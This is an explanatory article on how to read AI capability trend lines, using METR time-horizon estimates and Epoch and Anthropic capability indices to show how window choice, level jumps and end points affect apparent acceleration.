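# Recent and full-history trends in AI capability: when a faster recent slope is evidence of acceleration

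## What is being compared when a recent trend is set against the whole record?

Researchers often chart AI progress by plotting some measure of each model's capability against its release date. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points gives the pace of improvement. Many of these charts add a second, steeper line fitted only to models from the last two or three years.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, published both kinds of slope in January 2026. On its measure, the ability of the best models doubled about every 196 days over the record since 2019, and about every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The 196-day figure includes the models from 2024 onwards, so the ratio of the two figures, about 2.2, doesn't measure how much faster AI improves now than it did before 2024. A steep recent slope can also come from one sudden improvement, without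 a lasting change of pace.

### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from short tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds for a person), to long ones, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). For most tasks, the length is the average time skilled people took when they succeeded.

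A model then tries every task about eight times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR draws an S-shaped curve through the results:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. So when a task's length equals the horizon, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025).

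A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model with that horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current estimates, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

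The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), published by the AI data research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The index combines benchmarks because each one can rank models only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 87% on the mock AIME at its medium setting and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. None of these tests alone is a good measure of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the ECI uses models that took several of the tests to put the results on a common scale.

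The stitching uses another S-curve. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Release dates play no part in the calculation, so if capability then rises in a roughly straight line over time (it does), that is a finding and not an assumption. The units are arbitrary. On the public index Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those two.

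Trend lines on both measures usually run through *frontier models* only, which here means models that scored higher than every earlier release. In Epoch AI's analysis of December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of the 149 models qualify. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 but does not qualify, because Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0 three weeks earlier.

### Why one axis is logarithmic and the other is not

Time horizons range from seconds to hours. On a linear axis that reaches the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of November 2025, GPT-2's two seconds and GPT-4's three and a half minutes would both appear close to zero. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling has the same height, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two, so steady doubling makes a straight line. For models up to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fit much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

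The ECI needs no such treatment because the S-curve already contains a logarithm. Each additional point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark (the expected share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by the same factor. The time-horizon formula has $\log h$ and $\log t$ where the ECI formula has $C_m$ and $D_b$. The logarithm of the time horizon is therefore itself a capability score, with difficulty measured in human working time.

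Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. It fits fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. In their conversion, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as anchors, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly 4.5 ECI points. This conversion is rough, but it explains why people read the two charts together. A straight line means a constant doubling time on METR's chart and a constant number of points a year on the ECI's.

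### Fitting a line and reading its slope

The trend line on such a chart is nearly always a *least-squares* line, which minimizes the sum of the squared *residuals*. A point's residual is the vertical gap between it and the line. Because the residuals are squared, one point four units off the line adds as much to the sum as sixteen points one unit off. A single unusual model can therefore tilt the line, especially if it is near either end of the date range. On a logarithmic axis, a residual represents a ratio, so a model whose horizon is twice what the line predicts is one doubling above it.

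The slope on METR's chart comes out in doublings per unit of time. The *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double if it follows the trend, is the inverse:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{1}{\text{slope in doublings per unit of time}}$$

In METR's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a factor of 5.33, or 2.415 doublings, in 273 days. The slope is 2.415 / 273 = 0.00885 doublings a day, and the doubling time is 1 / 0.00885, or 113 days. Two hand-picked models make a poor trend. A least-squares fit uses all the points, but its slope is converted to a doubling time in the same way. If the fit uses natural logarithms, as statistical software often does, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope. A shorter doubling time means a faster pace, and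 halving the doubling time doubles the slope.

Any slope estimated from limited data is uncertain, and researchers often express this uncertainty as a *95% confidence interval*. The method that produces this range would, if its assumptions hold, capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days over the whole record, using models up to spring 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, they randomly resampled their task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and refitted everything each time. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the individual runs, but not in which models companies released, because every resample kept the same models.

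### Three things called acceleration

People use the word "acceleration" for at least three patterns, which would look different on a chart with enough points.

A *steeper slope* looks like a bend in the chart. The points rise at one steady rate until the *break date* and at a faster steady rate afterwards, with no jump on the date itself. The *slope ratio* is the slope after the break date divided by the slope before it. On METR's chart, the doubling time would change from one constant value to a smaller one.

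A *level jump* is a one-off rise, after which the pace may be the same as before. Suppose an index gains 10 points a year for two years, jumps 10 points overnight, and then gains 10 points a year for two more. If the models are evenly spaced in time, a single least-squares line over the four years rises by 13.75 points a year, which is faster than the index moved at any time except the night of the jump. A recent line that begins just after the jump gives the correct 10 points a year, but one that begins half a year before the jump gives nearly 14, which looks like a change of pace.

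Whether a trend shows a one-time jump or a lasting change in slope can depend on which models are included. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi discussed a METR study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). He accepted that, on public models alone, one could argue for a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thought that explanation was no longer possible once the company's unreleased models were added.

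*Superexponential growth* curves upwards even on a logarithmic axis, because the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (180 days, 162, 146 and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 days, at which point the formula gives infinity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, and milder superexponential curves, such as a quadratic, which do not. On the ECI's linear axis, the counterpart of a shrinking doubling time is a yearly gain in points that keeps growing.

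A slope ratio above 1 does not distinguish a sudden change in slope from a steady upward curve, because if an upward curve is split at any date and a straight line is fitted to each part, the later line is steeper. The patterns can also occur together. On three of the four measures in its 2026 study, Epoch AI got the best predictions by combining a jump in level with a steeper slope, both at the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

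### Recent against earlier

A *whole-record trend* is one straight line through every data point in the series, including the recent ones. A *recent trend* uses only models from after a chosen start date, and an *earlier trend* uses only models from before it. Whether progress has sped up depends on how the recent slope compares with the earlier one. The whole-record slope is a poor baseline for this comparison because it already includes the recent models. METR's 196-day figure, for example, can't be used as the earlier slope because its data include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

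Epoch AI's ECI data show how much comparing a recent slope with the whole record can understate a speed-up. The best fit using two connected straight lines puts the bend at 8 April 2024. Frontier scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of 85%. A single least-squares line through the same 17 scores rises by 10.9 points a year, and the recent slope is only 42% steeper than that. Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, lies 5.6 points below the single line, and every frontier model from o3 onwards lies above it, as would be expected if the trend bent upward.

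The shrinkage gets worse with time. Suppose the pace doubles from 8 points a year to 16 after the first two years of a record, and then never changes again. Two years later, with evenly spaced models, the whole-record line rises by 12 points a year, and the recent slope is 1.33 times as steep. Four years after that, the whole-record line rises by 14.75 points a year, and the recent slope is only 1.08 times as steep. The slope ratio, which compares the recent slope with the earlier one, is 2 throughout. Someone who tracked only the gap between the recent and whole-record slopes might think the acceleration had faded, but the gap shrank because models from the faster period made up more of the record.

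A level jump can even make the recent trend look like a slowdown. In the stair example, a recent line that starts after the jump rises by 10 points a year, compared with 13.75 for the whole record, although the underlying pace of the index never changed.

METR made the cleaner comparison in its study of Anthropic, using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI adds internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index. According to the passage quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

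Even here, the "earlier" period needs a start date as well as an end date. In thezvi's summary, the baseline for METR's overall estimate of a rough doubling runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts almost exactly that period as the fast one on the public index. If Anthropic's models followed a similar path, a baseline starting in 2022 would probably have given a larger ratio. But multiplying 1.9 by Epoch AI's 1.85 would not give the total speed-up, because the 1.9 describes a single company on its own index, while the 1.85 describes the best model from any company on the public one.

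## How much faster is the recent slope in METR's time-horizon record?

By METR's figures, the time horizon has grown 1.8 or 2.2 times as fast since the start of 2024 as over the whole record since 2019. The ratio is 1.8 on the task suite that METR used through 2025 and 2.2 on the one that replaced it in January 2026. METR measured largely the same models on both suites, so much of the difference comes from how it measured them.

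### The first paper

METR first estimated the doubling time at 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days (Kwa, West and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, March 2025). The 207-day figure quoted earlier comes from a revised version of that paper.

The team first measured ten models from 2023 to early 2025 on tasks of about a minute or longer, and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. Using only the 2024 models, they found a doubling time of about three months. Because the full data set spanned only two years and five doublings, they concluded that no extrapolation from it would be robust. They then wrote 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, which let them extend the record back to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

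The longer record gave a steadier estimate, but the recent trend was still faster. On the full suite, the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure. The two latest frontier models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues found this gap hard to distinguish from noise, although it remained when they changed the method, for example by giving partial credit instead of pass or fail. They had much less confidence in the 2024–2025 trend than in the long-run one because it was based on only six models.

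### How later models compared with both lines

Models released during the rest of 2025 give a rough test. The table below starts two lines at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes on the old suite, one doubling every 212 days and the other every 104 days. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Release | METR's estimate | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
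| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 66 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 96 | 167 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 135 | 334 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 137 | 345 |

All four models were above the slow line, even though that line starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already above the long-run trend. Measured in doublings, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were closer to the fast line, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was closer to the slow one.

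No single model's result can distinguish between the two predictions, because the interval for each of the four models includes both. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. But the errors in these estimates mostly come from the choice of tasks, and an easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model in the same direction. For that reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any one model's horizon, and four results on the same side of the slow line are stronger evidence than the separate intervals suggest.

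METR described these results in different ways. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. In January 2026, METR wrote that the rate it measured over 2025 was consistent with historical trends. A week earlier, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) had noted that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original time-horizon paper was published. That is a doubling every three and a half months, whereas seven-month doublings would have given a factor of 2.4. It also warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

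### The January 2026 table

The new edition, Time Horizon 1.1, came out on 29 January 2026 with 228 tasks, up from 170. METR published doubling times for three time windows under both editions. A doubling time of $d$ days corresponds to a yearly growth factor of $2^{365/d}$.

| Models included | Old suite, days | Growth per year | New suite, days | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 (162–223) | 3.6× | 196.5 | 3.6× |
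| 2023 onwards | 165.3 (129–211) | 4.6× | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 | 10.2× | 88.6 | 17.4× |

Dividing the first row by the last gives the ratios of 1.8 and 2.2. The gap looks larger in the new suite's yearly growth factors, where 17.4 is nearly five times 3.6, because those factors compound the difference over a year. METR gave no interval for either since-2024 figure, and moving the start date by one year changes the new suite's estimated doubling time from 131 days to 89.

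A proper slope ratio needs a doubling time for the years before 2024 alone, which the table doesn't give, but two models allow a rough estimate. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and the first GPT-4 had one of 3.5 minutes on the new suite in March 2023. That is 6.7 doublings in 1,489 days, or one every 222 days. The slope since 2024 would then be about 2.5 times the earlier one. On the old suite, the same GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, the early doubling time is 203 days, and the ratio is 1.9. A fit to all the early models could differ from both estimates.

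### Why the recent figure fell from 109 to 89 days

METR attributed the steeper trend since 2023 to two shifts in its time-horizon estimates. The estimates for older models fell, by 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (from 5.4 minutes to 3.5) and by 57% for the November 2023 version (from 8.5 to 3.6). The estimates for recent models rose, by 55% for GPT-5 (from 138 minutes to 214) and by 11% for Opus 4.5 (from 289 to 320).

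Both of those GPT-4 versions date from 2023, so they can't explain the change in the since-2024 figure. GPT-4o, from May 2024, falls in that period, and its estimated horizon also dropped, from 9.2 minutes under the old edition to about 5 under the new one. Opus 4.5 came out 560 days later. The old estimates give 4.97 doublings between the two models and the new ones give 6.0, so the doubling time drops from 113 days to 93, which is close to the change in METR's fitted figures. The slope between them got steeper mainly because of the lower estimate for GPT-4o, which accounts for about 85% of the extra growth. The rest comes from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

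METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It had also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR attributes only a small share of the changes in estimates across all models to the new software, but for GPT-4o, either the new software or the new task set alone was enough to lower the estimate from 9.2 minutes to about six. GPT-4o's horizon also lies between 2 and 30 minutes, where, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, the relation between human working time and difficulty for AI has a kink.

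The whole-record figure hardly changed, partly because METR did not rerun the three earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on the new suite. The 196.5-day figure therefore comes from a "stitched" series that joins those models' old estimates to new ones for later models. The straight line fits the revised points slightly less well, as one would expect if the revision made the record more bent. Joining the old and new estimates may have added to the bend. If the new suite would have lowered GPT-3.5's estimate as it lowered GPT-4's, the stitched series understates the growth between them.

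METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the new suite. That percentage is the drop in the doubling time, from 165 days to 131, which corresponds to a 26% steeper slope.

### What the intervals cover

The new since-2023 figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warned that this is not very reassuring. METR builds the intervals by resampling tasks, so the old one indicates how far the estimate might move if the whole suite were replaced with a new sample of similar tasks.

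METR replaced much less than that. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 155 came from the old one, and METR left 102 of those unchanged. With so many tasks in common, the estimate should move less than it would with a completely new sample, so a shift almost to the edge of the interval is larger than chance would normally produce. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different underlying trend.

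The choice of models also changed, and the interval doesn't account for that choice. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old data. Of the rest, some were no longer available and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The number of state-of-the-art models fell from 17 to 11.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's S-shaped success curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had included a regularization penalty on $\beta^2$, the square of the curve's steepness. The penalty made every curve a little too flat.

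Flattening a model's curve moves its 50% point further from the middle of the suite's range of task lengths. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so its 50% point is already towards the long tasks and moves to longer ones, while a weak model's moves to shorter ones. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of the newest models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep.

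The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell 8%, from 320 minutes in the January table to about 4.9 hours in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026.

Even a 20% cut to the last value would change the slope only slightly. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 8.2 times in two years. The cut removes a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 92 days. The January figure of 88.6 days is therefore probably a few days too short, but correcting it would leave most of the gap to 196 days.

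Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and its corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. This exceeded what either trend predicts for ten weeks of growth from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, which is 6.3 hours on the whole-record trend and 8.7 hours on the since-2024 trend. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend would have implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

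But a few tasks account for much of that result. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which lies between the two predictions. The drop came almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which involve machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate. METR also tried other reasonable ways of fitting the curves, and most lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

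### Figures that are not like for like

"Four months" is commonly used as shorthand for several different METR doubling times. In July 2025 METR used it for the trend since 2024 on the old suite. It is also close to the 131-day doubling time since 2023 on the new suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, which showed seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives four months for 2024–2025 and three months for 2025 alone, and settles on growth of about ten times a year. METR's January table has nearly the same two doubling times, but for windows that start a year earlier, in 2023 and 2024.

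In the March 2025 paper, the horizon at 80% success doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the horizon at 50%. By early 2026, commenters on the forum post thought the two trends had diverged, with the 80% horizon back on a slower slope after o3. It is therefore no longer safe to use the doubling time for one to estimate the other.

Later fits also leave out the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted its warning about values above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, fits its own lines to METR's data and omits models above 16 hours, which it describes as METR's rule. Omitting models because they scored too high tends to make the recent slope too shallow.

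*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, presented new evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Slopes from these tasks are not directly comparable with the January figures. In the previous revision, about a third of the tasks were new, and the since-2024 doubling time fell by 19%. A like-for-like comparison would also need the 2024 models' results on the new tasks, because the estimate for GPT-4o contributed so much to the steeper trend in that revision.

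## How does the choice of window change the answer?

METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Both figures use the same task suite and the same kind of fit, so the whole difference comes from a few models released in 2023. A start date can matter this much because the models at either end of a window affect the slope most.

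### Why the first and last models count most

For models with release dates $x_i$ and scores $y_i$, the least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average date and $\bar{y}$ the average score. If one model's score rises by one unit, the slope changes by that model's distance from the average date, divided by the sum on the bottom. A model released exactly on the average date has no effect on the slope, however high or low it scores. The first and last models have the largest effects, in opposite directions: a higher last score makes the line steeper, and a higher first score makes it flatter.

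The simplest fit uses only the two end points. In the earlier example, these were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), which gave a doubling time of 113 days. OpenAI's o3 came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 16 April 2025, with a horizon of 121 minutes. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 1.40 times in 222 days, or once every 158 days. The later start makes the doubling time 40% longer because it leaves out the 51 days in which the best horizon doubled.

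A fit to every frontier model in the window is steadier than a line through the two end points, but it still depends heavily on them. Adding o3 and GPT-5 (7 August 2025, 214 minutes) to the end points gives a least-squares doubling time of 120 days. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is again 158 days. GPT-5 has almost no effect on the slope of that second fit, because its release falls within two days of the average date of the three remaining models. In the four-model fit, doubling Opus 4.5's horizon would shorten the doubling time from 120 days to 85, while doubling GPT-5's would shorten it only to 108.

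The same thing happens to a chart that always shows, say, the last nine months. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops out of the window, the trend slows from 120 days to 158, although no company has released anything new.

A longer window makes the slope less sensitive to the last model's result. If $n$ models are evenly spaced with a gap $g$ between releases, one extra doubling in the last model's horizon raises the slope by $6/(g\,n(n+1))$. Going from four models to eight cuts that effect by almost three quarters. But the slope over a longer window also takes longer to reflect a real change of pace.

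### What a whole-record doubling time hides

The formula for the slope also shows how a whole-record trend combines the earlier and the recent one. Split the models at some date into an earlier group of $n_E$ and a recent group of $n_R$. Each model's distance from the overall average date is its distance from its own group's average plus the distance between that average and the overall one. When these distances are squared and added up, the cross terms cancel, because distances from a group's own average sum to zero. The spread in dates $S$, which is the sum on the bottom of the formula, therefore has three parts:

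$$S = S_E + S_R + S_B, \qquad S_B = \frac{n_E n_R}{n_E + n_R}(\bar{x}_R - \bar{x}_E)^2$$

$S_E$ and $S_R$ are the spreads within each group, and $S_B$ comes from the distance between the groups. The sum on top splits in the same way, which gives

$$b = \frac{S_E}{S}\,b_E + \frac{S_R}{S}\,b_R + \frac{S_B}{S}\,b_B$$

The whole-record slope is a weighted average of the earlier slope $b_E$, the recent slope $b_R$, and the slope $b_B$ of the line that joins the two groups' average points. Their weights are the shares of the total spread in dates that lie within the earlier group, within the recent group, and between the two groups, respectively.

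To show how the weights are distributed across METR's record, eight frontier models are enough: GPT-2, the two GPT-4 versions from 2023, GPT-4o, and the four 2025 models used above. The list omits GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and a few others, but it gives doubling times close to METR's, at 189 days over the whole record (METR has 196) and 90 days since 2024 (METR has 89).

| Part | Share of the spread in dates | Doublings per year | Doubling time, days |
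|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier slope (3 models, 2019–2023) | 39% | 1.5 | 242 |
| Recent slope (5 models, 2024–2025) | 4% | 4.0 | 90 |
| Slope between the two groups' averages | 57% | 2.1 | 176 |
| Whole record | 100% | 1.9 | 189 |

The recent group has five of the eight models but only 4% of the weight, because those five came out within 19 months and the record covers almost seven years. If progress had stopped in 2024 and all five models had the same horizon of 76 minutes, which is their average on the logarithmic scale, the whole-record doubling time would be 206 days. That is only 17 days longer than with a doubling every 90 days since 2024.

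The recent models affect the whole-record slope through their average level, which helps determine the slope between the early and recent groups. A whole-record doubling time therefore reflects how much capability has risen since the early models, but tells us almost nothing about how fast it is rising now.

GPT-2 has by far the most influence, accounting for 72% of the spread in dates among the eight models. If its horizon were one second instead of two, the whole-record doubling time would be 176 days. METR's full fit also includes GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which reduces GPT-2's influence.

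When models are evenly spaced in time, the weights depend only on the share of the record that counts as recent. If that share is $p$, the earlier slope has weight $(1-p)^3$, the recent slope $p^3$, and the slope between the two groups' averages $3p(1-p)$. For two equal halves, the weights are one eighth, one eighth and three quarters. In the earlier example of an index with one overnight jump, the slope is 10 points a year within each half and 15 between the averages. Only the slope between the averages includes the jump, and its weight of three quarters produces the misleading result of 13.75 points a year.

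### Claude Mythos Preview and the break next to the last model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, contains a clear example of a result that depends on the window. Anthropic wanted to know whether its own progress had sped up, because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI systems that help compress two years of progress into one.

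To find out, Anthropic placed its models on the AECI, using the best-scoring setting of each and dropping every model that did not set a new company record. It then fitted two connected straight lines three times, with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the card, lists the slopes given in the legend of Anthropic's chart, in AECI points a year:

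| Break at | Released | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly depends on where the break is placed. The later slope more than doubles when the break moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, because Mythos Preview is then the only model after the break. The three ratios of later to earlier slope are just below 2, exactly 2 and far above 2.

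A little algebra explains most of this. Suppose the last model lies $J$ points above an old line with slope $s$, and the break is a time $T$ before that model. A new line from the old one at the break up to the last model has a slope of $s + J/T$, so

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{sT}$$

The ratio grows without limit as the break moves closer to the last model. In Anthropic's later figures, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, or about 156 days ahead of the trend. The formula gives a ratio of 3.6 if the break is at Opus 4.6, 61 days before Mythos Preview, 2.2 if it is at Opus 4.5, and 1.8 if it is at Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's ratios differ from these because its fit also counts the models in between.

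Release timing affects the result almost as much as the choice of break. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If it had announced the model a month later, the formula would give 2.4 instead of 3.6 for the break at Opus 4.6.

Anthropic described the error bars on Mythos Preview as quite large, partly because few of its benchmarks were hard enough for the model, and said it did not know whether the new trend would continue. It also repeated the estimation as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a good check because the newest model is always an end point, which has extra influence on the slope, but the card does not give the results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*,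 Benjamin Todd thought that Mythos might be an acceleration, especially on tasks where a model acts on its own. But he called it "just a single data point" and suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain, might explain it.

### What the next Claude models added

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At 13.6 points a year, those gaps equal about four weeks and five months of progress, respectively.

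The old line has a slope of 13.6 here, but 15.7 in the Mythos Preview card. A likely reason, given in AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, is that Anthropic made a mistake in the Mythos Preview card, which it fixed in the Opus 4.7 card. The scale is anchored by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, but Anthropic accidentally gave that score to a later, upgraded model with the same name. If the upgraded model was stronger, the 20 points between it and GPT-5 covered a smaller gap in ability, which stretched the scale and made every slope too steep. But stretching the scale multiplies the slopes before and after a break by the same factor, so this mistake cannot have produced the ratio of 4.28.

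Opus 4.7 did not lower that ratio either, because the calculation uses only models that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3, and again left the slope ratios unchanged. Two new models close to the old trend had no effect on a statistic meant to show whether the trend had changed. The rule is defensible, since a smaller or cheaper model is little evidence of the limit of what a company can build, but it means that after an unusually strong model, only another record can change the result.

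That record came in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic estimated at 161.3 points (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4), compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The slope of 67.4 points a year from the Opus 4.6 break implies a gain of about 12 points over the nine weeks between the two models, and a slope of 28.8 implies about 5. The actual gain was 2.4 points, or about 14 a year, almost exactly the old pace. The two models' intervals overlap too much to measure the new slope from this gain. Anthropic concluded that its models were on the same line as before, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump".

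In April, Anthropic wrote that its trajectory "bent upward". After Mythos 5, the apparent bend looked more like a jump in level. But in its November 2026 assessment, which also covered unreleased models, METR put the break in October 2025 and found the ratio of 1.9 described earlier.

### Trying many start dates

Trying several windows helps guard against a lucky or unlucky choice. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for a different quantity, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. Using about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, the paper estimates that better training methods halved this amount every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

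To see whether this progress had sped up, they added a variable that was 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later ones, which let the doubling time differ between the two periods. They ran the analysis for each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the 2017 cutoff. It was also faster after the other four, but usually only marginally.

An article that reported only the 2017 cutoff would have shown a striking acceleration. Ho and his co-authors concluded that the five results together were not strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said their method had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one. Their data were also sparse before 2017, so the earlier side of the 2017 comparison, the only striking one, rested on relatively few models. All five results pointed in the same direction, but they provide weaker support than five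 independent results would, because the analyses share nearly all their data.

This table repeats the exercise with the eight METR models. Each row is a least-squares fit to all the listed models from the start date onwards, and every window ends with Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| First model in the window | Models | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 8 | 189 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 | 131 |
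| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6 | 104 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 | 120 |
| o3, April 2025 | 3 | 158 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 | 188 |

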